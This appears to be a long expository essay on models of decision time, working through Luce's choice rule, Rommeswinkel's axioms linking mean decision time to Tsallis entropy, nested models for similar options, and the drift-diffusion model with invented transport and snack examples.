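Positivity fails as well. A race with a single option whose rate is 1 takes an average time of 1, and adding a rival with a rate of 3 reduces the average to 0.25. Adding options always makes the race faster, because any of them can end it. People usually slow down when they have more to choose from, so this race is a poor model unless something else changes with the menu, such as the threshold in the race model of Usher, Olami and McClelland. Scaling the rates to have the same total on every menu would restore sufficiency, but every menu would then take equally long, which still violates positivity.

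Independence holds trivially. It applies when C and D have the same total weight, which in the race means the same total rate, so decisions take as long from C as from D, both before and after E is added.

The race is also inconsistent with Luce's claim that people make rare responses more slowly. *A secretary for Messrs. Luce and Mallows* (2026) gives a short proof that the winner's finishing time has the same distribution whichever option wins. With rates of 1 and 3, for example, both responses take 0.25 on average. So Luce's rule for choice probabilities, by itself, constrains decision times very little.

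### A rule that looks only at the favourite

Suppose that decision time, apart from a constant, equals 1 minus the probability of the favourite:

T(A) = 1 − (largest choice probability in A).

The formula is a sensible measure of how hard a choice is. It depends only on choice probabilities, changes smoothly with them, and is hardly affected by an option that the person hardly ever chooses. Choosing from a pair takes longer than choosing from a single option. If the probabilities follow Luce's rule, the formula satisfies every condition except independence.

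We can see the failure by adding a ferry with a weight of 1.8 and a taxi with a weight of 0.2 to the transport example. The traveller splits 50/50 between airplane and bus, which gives a time of 0.5, and 90/10 between ferry and taxi, which gives 0.1. Both pairs have a total weight of 2, so the car, with a weight of 3, is chosen 60% of the time when we add it to either. The probabilities are then 20%, 20% and 60% in the first menu and 36%, 4% and 60% in the second. The highest probability is 60% in both, so both times are 0.4. Independence fails because it requires the menu with airplane and bus to still take longer.

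With Shannon entropy, the two pairs still have different decision times after the car is added to each. The table's formula gives 1.5 and about 1.0 seconds for the pairs alone, and 1.9 and 1.7 seconds with the car. The gap shrinks to 40% of its original size because the traveller rejects the car only 40% of the time.

It is not obvious which of these is more realistic. A traveller who first checks whether the car is good enough, and usually finds that it is, might never compare the other options closely. The probability of choosing the favourite would then be a reasonable guide to the decision time, and independence would not hold.

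### Red and blue buses

Near-duplicate options violate independence for another reason. The economist Gérard Debreu raised them as an objection to Luce's rule in 1960, and Rommeswinkel adds invented decision times to that objection.

| Menu | Choice probabilities | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bus only, or red bus only | 100% | 0.5 s |
| Blue bus, red bus | 50%, 50% | 1.0 s |
| Airplane, blue bus | 50%, 50% | 1.5 s |
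| Blue bus, car | 25%, 75% | 1.3 s |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 12.5%, 12.5%, 75% | 1.4 s |
| Airplane, blue bus, car | 20%, 20%, 60% | 1.9 s |

A traveller who doesn't care about the colour of a bus chooses the car 75% of the time and the blue bus 25%. When the menu also includes a red bus, the two buses split the 25% equally and the car keeps its 75%. The car was three times as likely as the blue bus and is now six times as likely, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

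The times violate independence even in the smallest menus. The traveller takes half a second when the only option is the airplane, and the same when it is the red bus. When the blue bus is added to either menu, it gets half the choices. Independence therefore requires the two resulting pairs to take equally long, but the traveller takes 1.5 seconds to choose between the airplane and the blue bus and only 1.0 second to choose between the two buses. The same pairs also violate sufficiency, since both have choice probabilities of 50/50.

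It makes sense for this traveller to choose quickly between the buses, because it doesn't matter which one they board. The conditions don't suit a menu that contains both buses, although IIA and independence still hold among the airplane, the blue bus and the car. Rommeswinkel addresses this by grouping similar options and imposing independence only between groups.

IIA can fail for reasons other than similarity. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) lists two well-known effects. People tend to choose an option more often when it becomes a compromise between extremes, and when we add an option that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rivals. Grouping similar options does not obviously help with either effect. For example, adding an expensive kettle might make people choose a medium-priced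 one more often, even though all the kettles are quite distinct.

### Independence without stages

Independence would be easy to justify if people decided in stages, because a slower sub-menu would then always make the whole menu slower. The traveller might first decide whether to drive and, if not, choose between the airplane and the bus. The average time would be the time for the first decision plus 40% of the time for the second. Replacing airplane and bus with ferry and taxi leaves the first decision at 60/40 and makes the second quicker, so the total must fall.

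At least in large menus, people seem to mix searching with comparing rather than make a series of separate decisions. Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, tracked the eyes of 49 people who each made 200 choices from sets of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks. They typically began in the centre of the screen, moved to the top left and worked downwards. As time went on, they increasingly returned to snacks they had already seen, and these later looks lasted longer. They also left part of the menu unseen, and the unseen part grew with the size of the menu.

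Independence is a condition on average times, so it could hold for many kinds of process, including those without stages. For example, people who follow Luce's process of discarding options never stop to decide whether to drive. Yet if discards take no fixed time, their average times are a constant plus a multiple of Shannon entropy, which satisfies independence. The condition does require that a difficult comparison between two options still adds time when other options are present.

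Some of the most successful models of choice give reason to doubt independence. Funaki and colleagues describe a model by Krajbich and Rangel in which people stop when the best option is far enough ahead of the second best. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* cites evidence that people do stop when one option is sufficiently far ahead, and not when it reaches a fixed level. If decision time depended mainly on the gap between the top two options, independence could fail badly. The airplane and the bus are tied when they are the only options, while the ferry leads the taxi by 80 percentage points, so choosing between the airplane and the bus takes longer. When we add the car to both menus, it leads the airplane and the bus by 40 points but leads the ferry by only 24. The menu with the ferry should now take longer, which reverses the order. This example is only a rough guide, because the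 models compare accumulating evidence, not final choice probabilities, but it shows where a conflict is likely.

Thomas and colleagues also tested a model in which the chance of stopping rises with time spent and with the value of the best snack seen so far. This model described choices and decision times slightly better than its competitors, but a model that compares the snacks with one another did better once the analysis accounted for the link between looking and choosing. Someone who stops because one snack is good enough has no reason to work out which of two others is better.

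Hick's law does not help decide whether independence holds. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* notes that stopping when the best option is far enough ahead of the next can also produce the law. More generally, when all options are equally likely, entropy and the favourite's probability both rank menus by the number of options, so experiments with equally frequent lamps cannot distinguish a measure that satisfies independence from one that does not.

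For preferences, independence seems to us the condition that most needs direct evidence. It is most plausible when the menu is small, the options are distinct, and no option is so attractive that the person can safely ignore the rest.

### Testing the conditions with a limited number of choices

Positivity is the easiest condition to test on times, because the experimenter only has to compare decision times for pairs with those for single options. The requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen is harder to test. If a person never takes the bus in 1,000 choices, the true probability could be zero or 0.2%.

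Testing IIA takes a lot of data. Suppose the traveller really flies 25% of the time and drives 75%. In 100 choices, the observed share of flights will usually fall between 17% and 33%, and the estimated ratio of driving to flying between about 2 and 5. Seshadri and Ugander recount Luce's calculation that comparing the ratio in a pair with the ratio in a set of three would take thousands of observations.

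They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of observations any test needs grows at least as fast as the square root of *d*, where *d* is the sum of the sizes of all the menus tested. For every possible menu from 10 options, *d* is 5,110, and for 20 options it is over 10 million, so this minimum rises by a factor of about 45. If the test covers only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of options. An experimenter should therefore test IIA on the menus whose times matter. The older statistical tests are not much help, because in simulations they often reject IIA in data that satisfy it.

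To test sufficiency, the experimenter needs menus with different options but the same choice probabilities. Equal decision times across several such menus support the condition only for similar options, but a single clear difference refutes it. The probabilities will never match exactly, so the experimenter also has to show that the mismatch is too small to explain the difference in times.

No finite set of observations can strictly refute continuity, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of points. But an experimenter can test the claim about vanishing options in practice by adding an option, making it steadily less attractive, and checking whether the decision time returns to its original level. If the time levels off a tenth of a second higher, even when people almost never choose the option, that is evidence against continuity. Thomas and colleagues found that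 average times rose by about 85 milliseconds for each snack added, but some of the added snacks were attractive and made the choice itself harder, so this result does not settle the question.

A direct test of independence requires two sub-menus of equal total weight, and two larger menus made by adding the same option to each. Airplane and bus could form one sub-menu and ferry and taxi the other, with car as the added option. These menus would suit the test because the favourite's probability predicts equal decision times for the two larger menus, while entropy predicts a difference of about 0.2 seconds. If individual decision times have a standard deviation of one second, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 400 repetitions of each larger menu.

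Funaki and colleagues collected this much data, but they used it to test the conditions jointly. Thirty people in Germany and Japan made over 37,000 choices, each from four appliances under time pressure. From these choices, the researchers estimated each person's weights and calculated how evenly the person's choices should spread in each round. They measured evenness with Tsallis entropy, a family of measures with a parameter *r* that includes Shannon entropy. Decision times correlated with this entropy for every person, with an average rank correlation of 0.32.

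This is good evidence that people take longer over more even choices, but it barely tests independence, because every menu had four options and no sub-menu was timed on its own. The calculated probabilities also depend on assuming Luce's rule, even though some rounds could include the same appliance in two colours, which raises the red bus/blue bus problem again.

The estimates of *r* are a further reason for caution. When *r* is very large, Tsallis entropy ranks menus almost exactly as the favourite's probability does. The best-fitting value was above 30 for six of the thirty people. For five of them, the estimate was so uncertain that values below 1 were also possible. For the sixth, the confidence interval was 95 to 147, so a rule based only on the favourite's probability describes this person's times about as well as an entropy does.

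## Why these conditions make decision time an entropy of the choice probabilities

Suppose a person's choices and decision times satisfy positivity, IIA, continuity and independence, and the supply of options is rich. Rommeswinkel proves that the choices then follow Luce's rule, and that there are a positive number *r* and a continuous, increasing function G such that, for every menu A,

G(T(A)) = Hᵣ(A).

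Here T(A) is the average decision time, as before, and Hᵣ(A) is the Tsallis entropy of the menu's choice probabilities:

Hᵣ(A) = (1 − p₁ʳ − … − pₙʳ)/(r − 1).

At r = 1 this formula would divide zero by zero, so its limit as r approaches 1, Shannon entropy with natural logarithms, takes its place. The family is named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, who introduced it to physics in 1988, but information theorists already knew of it. *Some functional equations related to the characterizations of information measures* (2013) lists it as the entropy of degree alpha, or Havrda–Charvát entropy.

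The function G can stretch or compress the time scale but cannot change the order of the menus, so one menu takes longer than another exactly when its entropy is higher. Conversely, if choices follow Luce's rule and some Hᵣ orders the menus by decision time in this way, all four conditions hold. Rommeswinkel calls this combination the Luce-Hick model because it joins Luce's rule to a generalised form of Hick's law.

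### How the proof works

Continuity implies that menus with the same choice probabilities take equally long, so we can treat each menu as just a list of probabilities. We then need to score the lists so that the scores order them by decision time. We can give every single-option menu a score of 0.

Let C and E be menus with no option in common, and let x be the probability of choosing something from C when both are available. For a given x, independence means that replacing C with a slower menu makes the combined menu slower, whatever E is. Independence alone would allow a hard C and a hard E to take extra time when combined. IIA helps to exclude that, because it lets us regroup the options freely. Merging a menu made of two hard parts, half and half, with a menu made of two easy parts gives the same list of probabilities as merging two menus that each have one hard part and one easy part.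 Rommeswinkel uses this to show that we can choose the score so that C and E contribute to it separately.

Regrouping also determines how much C contributes. C's own score enters with a multiplier that depends on x. Now suppose C has probability y within a sub-menu that itself has probability x. If we calculate the score by way of the sub-menu, we apply the multiplier for y and then the multiplier for x. If we split C off directly, we apply the multiplier for xy. The two calculations have to agree, so the multiplier for xy is the product of the other two. The only continuous multipliers with this property are powers, xʳ. Continuity also makes r positive, since a sub-menu that the person almost never reaches must contribute almost nothing. We now have

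score(C ∪ E) = xʳ × score(C) + (1 − x)ʳ × score(E) + h(x),

where h(x) is the score of a pair with probabilities x and 1 − x.

To find h, take a menu of three options with probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y. We can set apart the option with probability x and then divide the rest, or begin with the option with probability y. Both must give the same score:

h(x) + (1 − x)ʳ h(y/(1 − x)) = h(y) + (1 − y)ʳ h(x/(1 − y)).

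Information theorists know this equation well and call the case r = 1 the fundamental equation of information theory. *A functional equation related to generalized entropies and the modular group* (2019) traces that case to Tverberg and the general case to Daróczy.

When r is not 1, there is a quick way to the solution through a menu of four options. Let their probabilities be xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y), as if the person made one choice with probabilities x and 1 − x and then, whatever the outcome, another with probabilities y and 1 − y. Dividing the menu by x first gives h(x) + (xʳ + (1 − x)ʳ) h(y). Dividing it by y first gives h(y) + (yʳ + (1 − y)ʳ) h(x). If we set these equal and rearrange, we get

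h(x)/(1 − xʳ − (1 − x)ʳ) = h(y)/(1 − yʳ − (1 − y)ʳ).

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both must equal a constant. This makes h a multiple of the Tsallis entropy of the pair. Splitting off one option at a time extends the result to menus of any size, and positivity ensures that higher entropy means a longer time.

When r = 1, both denominators are zero and this argument fails. We can use equally likely options instead. Twelve equal options divide into three groups of four, so the score for twelve is the score for three plus the score for four. Scores add where numbers multiply, as in Luce's argument about latencies, and with continuity the solution is again a logarithm. Unequal probabilities follow by grouping. If we divide four equal options into a group of one and a group of three, then

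log 4 = h(¼) + ¾ log 3.

In bits, h(¼) is 2 − 0.75 × 1.585 = 0.81, which is the Shannon entropy of the choice between airplane and car. The same method works for every fraction, and continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

Solving for h requires a regularity assumption only at r = 1. According to *A functional equation related to generalized entropies and the modular group*, Daróczy found the solutions for other values of r without assuming that h is continuous. At r = 1, the only measurable solutions are multiples of Shannon entropy, and measurability is a much weaker requirement than continuity. *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011) derives Shannon and Tsallis entropy from a different set of conditions, and there too the conditions for the two differ only in whether a power is 1 or another number.

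### Expected utility with one assumption removed

The theorem is closely related to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences over lotteries. They showed that people act as if they maximise expected utility if and only if their preferences form a consistent ranking and satisfy continuity and independence. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a formal version of this result. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, describes mixture sets, the algebra economists often use to state it. In a mixture set, we can combine any two things in any proportion, as a coin toss combines two prizes, and combining a thing with itself gives that same thing.

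Rommeswinkel keeps the assumptions of consistent ranking, continuity and independence, but drops the assumption that mixing a thing with itself changes nothing, because even a choice between identical buses can take time.

If we put the assumption back, the entropy disappears. Combining C with an exact copy of itself would have to leave its score unchanged:

xʳ × score(C) + (1 − x)ʳ × score(C) + h(x) = score(C).

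This can hold for menus with different scores only if xʳ + (1 − x)ʳ = 1, which makes r equal to 1, and if h(x) = 0. The score of a combination is then the weighted average of the scores of its parts, which is the expected utility formula. So the entropy term is exactly what the usual assumption rules out. (Strictly, Rommeswinkel's structure is not just a more general kind of mixture set. An example of Mongin's satisfies the usual axioms without allowing free regrouping.)

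The formula can also describe tastes, where h(x) is the pleasure or discomfort of gambling itself. In 2008, Luce and three colleagues characterised the utility of gambling as expected utility plus an entropy. They had to assume that people value two gambles received together at the sum of their separate values, but Rommeswinkel's proof does not use this assumption.

### The transport times step by step

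The invented transport data follow the Luce-Hick model with r = 1 and a straight line for G. The decision time is 0.5 seconds plus one second per bit. Rommeswinkel derives these values from three assumptions about the traveller. A single option takes 0.5 seconds, an even choice between two takes 1.5 seconds, and the time spent deliberating doubles when a second decision, exactly like the first, follows every outcome of the first. Four equally likely options therefore take 2.5 seconds.

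The entropy of the choice among airplane, bus and car is the sum of the three options' contributions. The airplane and the bus each contribute 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits, and the car contributes 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44 bits. The total is 1.37 bits, so the predicted time is 1.87 seconds, which rounds to the 1.9 seconds in the data.

We can check this total by dividing the choice in two different ways:

| Opening decision | Entropy (bits) | Remaining decision | Contribution (bits) | Total |
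|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or not (60/40) | 0.971 | Airplane or bus (50/50) | 0.4 × 1 = 0.400 | 1.371 |
| Airplane or not (20/80) | 0.722 | Bus or car (25/75) | 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.649 | 1.371 |

The totals also agree for other values of r with the right multipliers. With r = 0.5, the first decision, about the car, has an entropy of 0.814, and the choice between airplane and bus has an entropy of 0.828. The traveller reaches the second decision 40% of the time, but its multiplier is the square root of 0.4, or 0.632. The total is 0.814 + 0.632 × 0.828 = 1.338. Starting with the airplane gives 0.683 + 0.894 × 0.732, which is also 1.338.

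### What r measures

When r = 1, a sub-decision counts in proportion to how often the person reaches it. It counts for more than that when r is below 1 and for less when r is above 1. For example, a sub-decision that the person reaches 40% of the time has a multiplier of 0.63 at r = 0.5, 0.4 at r = 1 and 0.16 at r = 2. At r = 2, the entropy is the probability that two separate choices from the menu would differ, which is 0.5 for a 50/50 split and 0.375 for a 25/75 split.

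The parameter also affects how entropy grows with the size of the menu. For n equally likely options, the formula becomes

Hᵣ = (n¹⁻ʳ − 1)/(1 − r),

or the natural logarithm of n when r = 1. The table shows this entropy as a multiple of its value for two options.

| Number of equal options | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 3 | 1.75 |
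| 16 | 7.2 | 4 | 1.9 |

As the number n of equally likely options grows, the entropy levels off at 1/(r − 1) if r is above 1 and grows without limit if r is 1 or less. At r = 2, the limit is twice the entropy for two options. As r approaches 0, the entropy approaches n − 1, so each added option raises it by the same amount.

If a person's decision times level off in large menus, we can conclude that r is above 1 only if we know that G is a straight line. Rommeswinkel notes that times can stay bounded while the entropy grows without limit. Times can also grow without limit while the entropy levels off. At r = 2, for example, the entropy of n equal options is 1 − 1/n, and an increasing function can turn this into the logarithm of n.

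### Menus that identify r

Choices between two options cannot identify r, however many we observe. Every Hᵣ is higher the closer a pair's probabilities are to 50/50, so every r puts the pairs in the same order. Menus of equally likely options cannot identify r either, since every r orders them by size. An experimenter has to compare menus that different values of r order differently.

One such comparison is between an 80/10/10 menu and a 50/50 pair. At r = 0.5, the three-option menu has the higher entropy, 1.05 against 0.83, so it should take longer. At r = 1, it has the lower entropy, 0.92 bits against 1, so it should take less time. The order switches at an r of about 0.85. If 60/20/20 replaces 80/10/10, the order switches at about 3.6. If a person takes longer over the pair than over 80/10/10, and longer still over 60/20/20, r must lie between about 0.85 and 3.6. These conclusions hold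 for any increasing G.

Rommeswinkel gives a condition, mixture cancellation, that singles out r = 1. If two menus take equally long but have their difficult parts in different places, they must still take equally long after we insert the same extra decision at the same place in both. The extra decision must not take more time when it accompanies a difficult choice than when it accompanies an easy one. In Rommeswinkel's example of pressing a key, deciding between the left and right hand should not affect the time needed to decide between the index finger and the little finger.

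For example, a person might face two menus, each with a left and a right half, and choose from each half 50% of the time. The first menu has two equally likely options on the left and one on the right, and the second has one on the left and two equally likely ones on the right. Both have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, so they take equally long. If we replace every option in the left half of each menu with two equally likely ones, the first menu has one option chosen half the time and four chosen an eighth of the time each, while the second has four options chosen a quarter of the time each. Both now have 2 bits of Shannon entropy, so a person with r = 1 still takes equally long over them. With r below 1 the menu of five takes longer, and with r above 1 the menu of four does. This seems to us a good test of Shannon entropy, provided the experimenter can get the probabilities right, because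 it doesn't depend on G and requires only two menus.

The higher r is, the less an extra decision counts towards decision time, although Rommeswinkel's description of a higher r as a "higher value of mixing" suggests the opposite. The printed definition does not settle this, since its formula and its explanation in words contradict each other, but an example does. Two successive 90/10 decisions lead to four options with probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. At r = 0.5, these four options have a higher entropy than a 40/60 pair (1.20 against 0.81), but at r = 1 the pair has the higher entropy (0.97 bits against 0.94). A lemma in the article's appendix confirms in general that extra decisions count less as r rises.

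The direction affects how we interpret experiments. Rommeswinkel suggests that choosing between two snacks may be simple, but that the choice becomes more complex as the menu grows. If so, and if an extra decision takes more time when it accompanies a difficult choice, r should be below 1 for snacks.

In the experiment with household appliances, Funaki and colleagues did find a best-fitting r below 1 for 24 of the 30 participants, and for 15 of them the whole 95% confidence interval was below 1. But for 11 people the estimate was zero to two decimal places, which is hard to interpret. All the menus had four options, and when r is very close to zero, the entropy ranks such menus by the product of their four probabilities. A menu with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% then ranks above one with 40%, 40%, 19% and 1%, because the 1% option makes the second product very small. Shannon entropy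 gives the opposite order, which seems more sensible, since the second menu has two tied favourites.

These estimates may therefore reflect errors in the smallest probabilities more than how people decide. The estimated weights behind these probabilities were sometimes very uncertain for unpopular appliances. For one participant's least popular item, the interval for the logarithm of the weight ran from −18.8 to −6.4. Fitting r separately for each person also raises the average rank correlation between entropy and decision time only modestly, from about 0.29 with r fixed at 1 to 0.32. For a few people the gain is much larger, and in one case the correlation doubles from 0.17 to 0.34.

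### Similar options in nests

The Luce-Hick model cannot account for the traveller who chooses quickly between a blue bus and a red bus. Rommeswinkel's nested version divides the options into categories, such as airplanes, buses and cars. Independence then applies only when the added options belong to different categories from the options already in the two sub-menus. Continuity applies separately to the category probabilities and to the probabilities within each category.

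In the nested model, a menu's score is the entropy of the choice between categories plus a contribution from each category S that the menu contains:

score = Hᵣ(category probabilities) + sum over S of P(S)ʳ × t_S(entropy within S).

Here P(S) is the probability of choosing something from category S, and t_S is an increasing function that gives how much a choice within that category adds. Each category also has its own r for the entropy within it.

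The red and blue bus data follow from setting every r to 1 and letting choices within a category take half as long per bit as choices between categories:

| Menu | Between categories (bits) | Within buses (bits, halved) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bus, red bus | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.0 s |
| Blue bus, car | 0.81 | 0 | 1.3 s |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 0.81 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125 | 1.4 s |
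| Airplane, blue bus | 1 | 0 | 1.5 s |
| Airplane, blue bus, car | 1.37 | 0 | 1.9 s |

For the menu with two buses and a car, the unhalved Shannon entropy of 12.5%, 12.5% and 75% is 1.06 bits. The traveller would take about 1.56 seconds to decide without nesting but takes 1.44 seconds with it, because the choice between the buses comes up only a quarter of the time and is easy.

The example also shows how independence works across categories. Choosing between the two buses takes 1.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds when the airplane is the only option. If we add the car to both menus, the traveller takes it 75% of the time from each. Independence therefore requires that choosing among the two buses and the car take longer than choosing between the airplane and the car, and it does, by about an eighth of a second.

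The nested model is much more flexible than the original. Choices between similar options can be faster or slower than choices between very different ones, and complexity can grow in one category but not in another. This makes the model more realistic but also harder to refute. It still makes predictions once we have measured the times for a few menus. If we assume r = 1 and straight lines for G and t_S, we can infer from the time for the menu with only the two buses that choices between buses take half as long per bit. The model then predicts 1.44 seconds for the two buses and the car without further adjustment.

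Under the model, an experimenter can also use the choices themselves to infer which options belong together. Two options are in the same category if the ratio of their choice probabilities is the same in every menu that offers both. This test can fail when there are few options. In the bus data, the traveller chooses the car three times as often as the airplane in every menu that offers both, so the test would put them in one category. It would separate them only if the experimenter added an option such as a second car in another colour, which would take half of the first car's choices and leave the airplane's share unchanged.

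### What the order of the menus leaves open

The theorem determines only how menus rank by average decision time, not how much longer one takes than another, because G can be any continuous, increasing function. If a person's times follow the model, so do the squares of those times, with the same r. So we can't conclude from the order alone that choosing among airplane, bus and car is 37% harder than choosing between airplane and bus, even though it has 37% more Shannon entropy. We can choose G so that pairs take exactly as long as the drift-diffusion model predicts, although this creates difficulties once there are three options. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the traveller takes longer to choose the car or the airplane from the same menu.

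The freedom to choose G also weakens Hick's law as evidence for r = 1. Rényi entropy is the logarithm of p₁ʳ + … + pₙʳ, divided by 1 − r. It ranks menus in the same order as Tsallis entropy with the same r, so we can choose G to make decision time a linear function of Rényi entropy. The Rényi entropy of n equally likely options is log n for every r, so a person with an r of 0.5 or 2 could also produce the straight line that Hick found with equally frequent lamps. We can tell these cases apart only by using menus with unequal probabilities.

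We can still use the order to make precise predictions for some menus if we have measured decision times for others. Suppose we have timed a person's choices from many pairs and know that r is 1. An 80/10/10 menu has 0.92 bits of entropy, and so does a pair with probabilities of about 34% and 66%. Both must take equally long whatever G is, so we can predict the time for the menu of three from the time for the pair. If r were 0.5, the 80/10/10 menu would have to take longer than any pair.

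The theorem also relies on richness, which no experiment can fully satisfy. Without an unlimited supply of options, the other conditions can hold while the conclusion fails. Suppose the airplane, the bus and the car are the only options in the world. Independence applies only to sub-menus with equal total weight, and apart from trivial cases the airplane and the bus are the only such pair. Independence therefore requires only that choosing between the airplane and the car takes as long as choosing between the bus and the car, which already follows from the two choices having the same probabilities. The time for all three options could be anything, including 0.6 seconds, which is shorter than for any pair, even though every Hᵣ is higher for 20/20/60 than for 25/75.

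Adding the train, which has the same weight as the bus and the car together, removes some of this freedom. Independence then requires the choice among airplane, bus and car to take longer than the choice between airplane and train, which takes 1.2 seconds. Each further option with the same weight as some sub-menu adds another such restriction. With enough of these options, only the entropies satisfy all the restrictions.

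A real experiment will supply only some of these restrictions, so its results can agree with every condition it tests and still not come from an entropy. People will also satisfy the conditions only approximately. *Some functional equations related to the characterizations of information measures* investigates whether a function that nearly satisfies an equation like the one for h must be close to one that satisfies it exactly, a problem mathematicians call stability. A positive answer would help with small errors in the score, but not with departures from Luce's rule, because the equation depends on being able to regroup the options freely.

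## The drift-diffusion model for two options and the axioms that characterise it

Rommeswinkel's conditions rank menus of any size by decision time, but they don't specify the function G or describe how a person decides. The drift-diffusion model (DDM) covers only menus of two options, but it describes how a person chooses between them and gives a formula for how long that takes. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until one is far enough ahead. The same evidence determines both the choice and the time, so average decision time is an exact function of the choice probability.

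### Gathering evidence until one option is ahead

Suppose a person is choosing between an apple and a banana and considers one piece of evidence at a time, such as a memory of eating one of them. Each piece favours the apple with probability 0.6 and the banana with probability 0.4. The person stops as soon as one fruit is ahead by two pieces of evidence, and chooses that fruit.

We can find out how often the person chooses the apple by pairing each sequence of evidence with its mirror image. The sequence apple, banana, apple, apple puts the apple two ahead. Its mirror image is banana, apple, banana, banana, which puts the banana two ahead. The first is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every sequence that leads the person to choose the apple, however long, because each contains exactly two more pieces for the apple than for the banana. The person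 therefore chooses the apple 2.25 times as often as the banana, or 69% of the time.

We can also calculate the average decision time. Each piece moves the lead towards the apple by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. When the person stops, the lead is 2 in the apple's favour 69% of the time and 2 in the banana's favour 31% of the time, which averages to 0.77 in the apple's favour. So the person needs 0.77/0.2 ≈ 3.8 pieces on average. A higher threshold makes choices more consistent but slower. Someone who waits for a lead of four pieces chooses the apple 84% of the time but needs 13.4 pieces on average.

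The DDM makes the pieces of evidence infinitely small and lets them arrive continuously. Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2019), in *A behavioral characterization of the Drift Diffusion Model and its multi-alternative extension*, describe the version for choices between goods. Two groups of neurons represent options *a* and *b*. Their average activities are the utilities *u(a)* and *u(b)*, and each fluctuates independently with noise of size σ. The net evidence for *a* over *b* at time *t* is

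Z(*t*) = [*u(a)* − *u(b)*] × *t* + σ√2 × W(*t*),

where W is standard Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. The √2 appears because the noise in the net evidence comes from both groups. The utility difference *u(a)* − *u(b)* is the drift, the average speed at which net evidence grows. The person chooses *a* if the net evidence reaches a threshold λ before it reaches −λ, and *b* if it reaches −λ first.

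### From utility differences to choices and times

Write P for the probability of choosing *a*. The model implies that

P = 1/(1 + exp(−λ[*u(a)* − *u(b)*]/σ²)),

average decision time = λ(2P − 1)/[*u(a)* − *u(b)*].

The formula for P means that the log-odds of choosing *a*, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the threshold times the utility difference, divided by σ². The formula for time has the same explanation as in the fruit example. The average net evidence at the moment of choice is λ(2P − 1), and dividing it by the average rate at which evidence grows gives the average time. When the utilities are equal, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the average time is the fraction's limit as the utility difference approaches zero, λ²/(2σ²).

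Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that without decision times, the DDM reduces to the much older logit model, the standard statistical model of choice in economics. Logit is Luce's rule with weights that grow exponentially with utility, so the DDM also implies Luce's rule for pairs.

Multiplying the utilities, the threshold and the noise by the same number changes nothing that we can observe. We can therefore set σ to 1 and measure utility and the threshold relative to the noise. The log-odds then equal λ times the utility difference, and we can use this to remove utility from the formula for time:

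average decision time = λ² × (2P − 1)/log(P/(1 − P)).

If the threshold stays the same, a pair's choice probabilities determine its average decision time. The table gives this time as a share of the time for a 50/50 pair, next to the pair's Shannon entropy.

| Probability of the likelier option | DDM time, relative to a 50/50 pair | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
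| 90% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Both columns rank the pairs in the same order, but entropy falls much faster. If decision times were proportional to entropy, a person would take about a twelfth as long to choose from the 99% pair as from an even pair, while the DDM predicts more than two fifths as long.

This difference is hard to detect in the middle of the range because measured times also include non-decision time. Suppose a person follows the DDM and takes 1 second to decide between an even pair, plus half a second of non-decision time. A straight line in entropy fitted to the measured times for the 50% and 90% pairs is off by less than a hundredth of a second at 75%, but by a tenth of a second at 99%. Only very uneven pairs separate the two formulas clearly, and those are the pairs for which choice probabilities are hardest to estimate.

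The slow decline also changes how we should interpret the digit experiment, in which adults took longer to compare close digits although they almost never made a mistake. In the DDM, a pair that people judge correctly 99% of the time takes twice as long as one they judge correctly 99.99% of the time. If adults make even occasional mistakes, a difference in error rates too small for the experimenter to notice could accompany a large difference in time. The experiment is still evidence against decision time being a linear function of entropy, but it doesn't rule out that choice probabilities determine decision times.

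### The three axioms

Conditions that mention only observable choices and decision times, not utility or evidence, would help to test the DDM. Baldassi and colleagues found three such conditions, which apply to a set of at least three options when we know, for every pair, how often the person chooses each option and the average decision time.

Positivity requires that the person sometimes chooses each option in every pair, and that every choice takes some time. Unlike Rommeswinkel's condition of the same name, it does not compare pairs with single options.

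The product rule concerns choices that go round in a circle. Write P(*a*, *b*) for the probability of choosing *a* from the pair {*a*, *b*}. For any three options,

P(*a*, *b*) × P(*b*, *c*) × P(*c*, *a*) = P(*a*, *c*) × P(*c*, *b*) × P(*b*, *a*).

The left side is the probability that someone who faces each pair once prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and yet *c* to *a*. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. People whose choices are noisy will sometimes choose in cycles, but under the product rule the two directions are equally likely. Together with positivity, the rule is equivalent to Luce's rule for pairs. It is weaker than IIA over all menus because it does not restrict choices among three or more options.

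Invariance is the condition that connects times with choices. Let P now be the probability of the likelier option in a pair. Baldassi and colleagues call P − ½ the accuracy of the comparison and the log-odds of the likelier option its ease. Invariance requires that, with the same constant for every pair,

average decision time = constant × (P − ½)/log(P/(1 − P)).

The theorem is that a person's choice probabilities and average times satisfy these three axioms if and only if some DDM, with one threshold for all pairs, produces them. The data then determine the threshold and the utility differences exactly, relative to the noise:

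λ = √(average time × log-odds/(2P − 1)), and utility difference = log-odds/λ.

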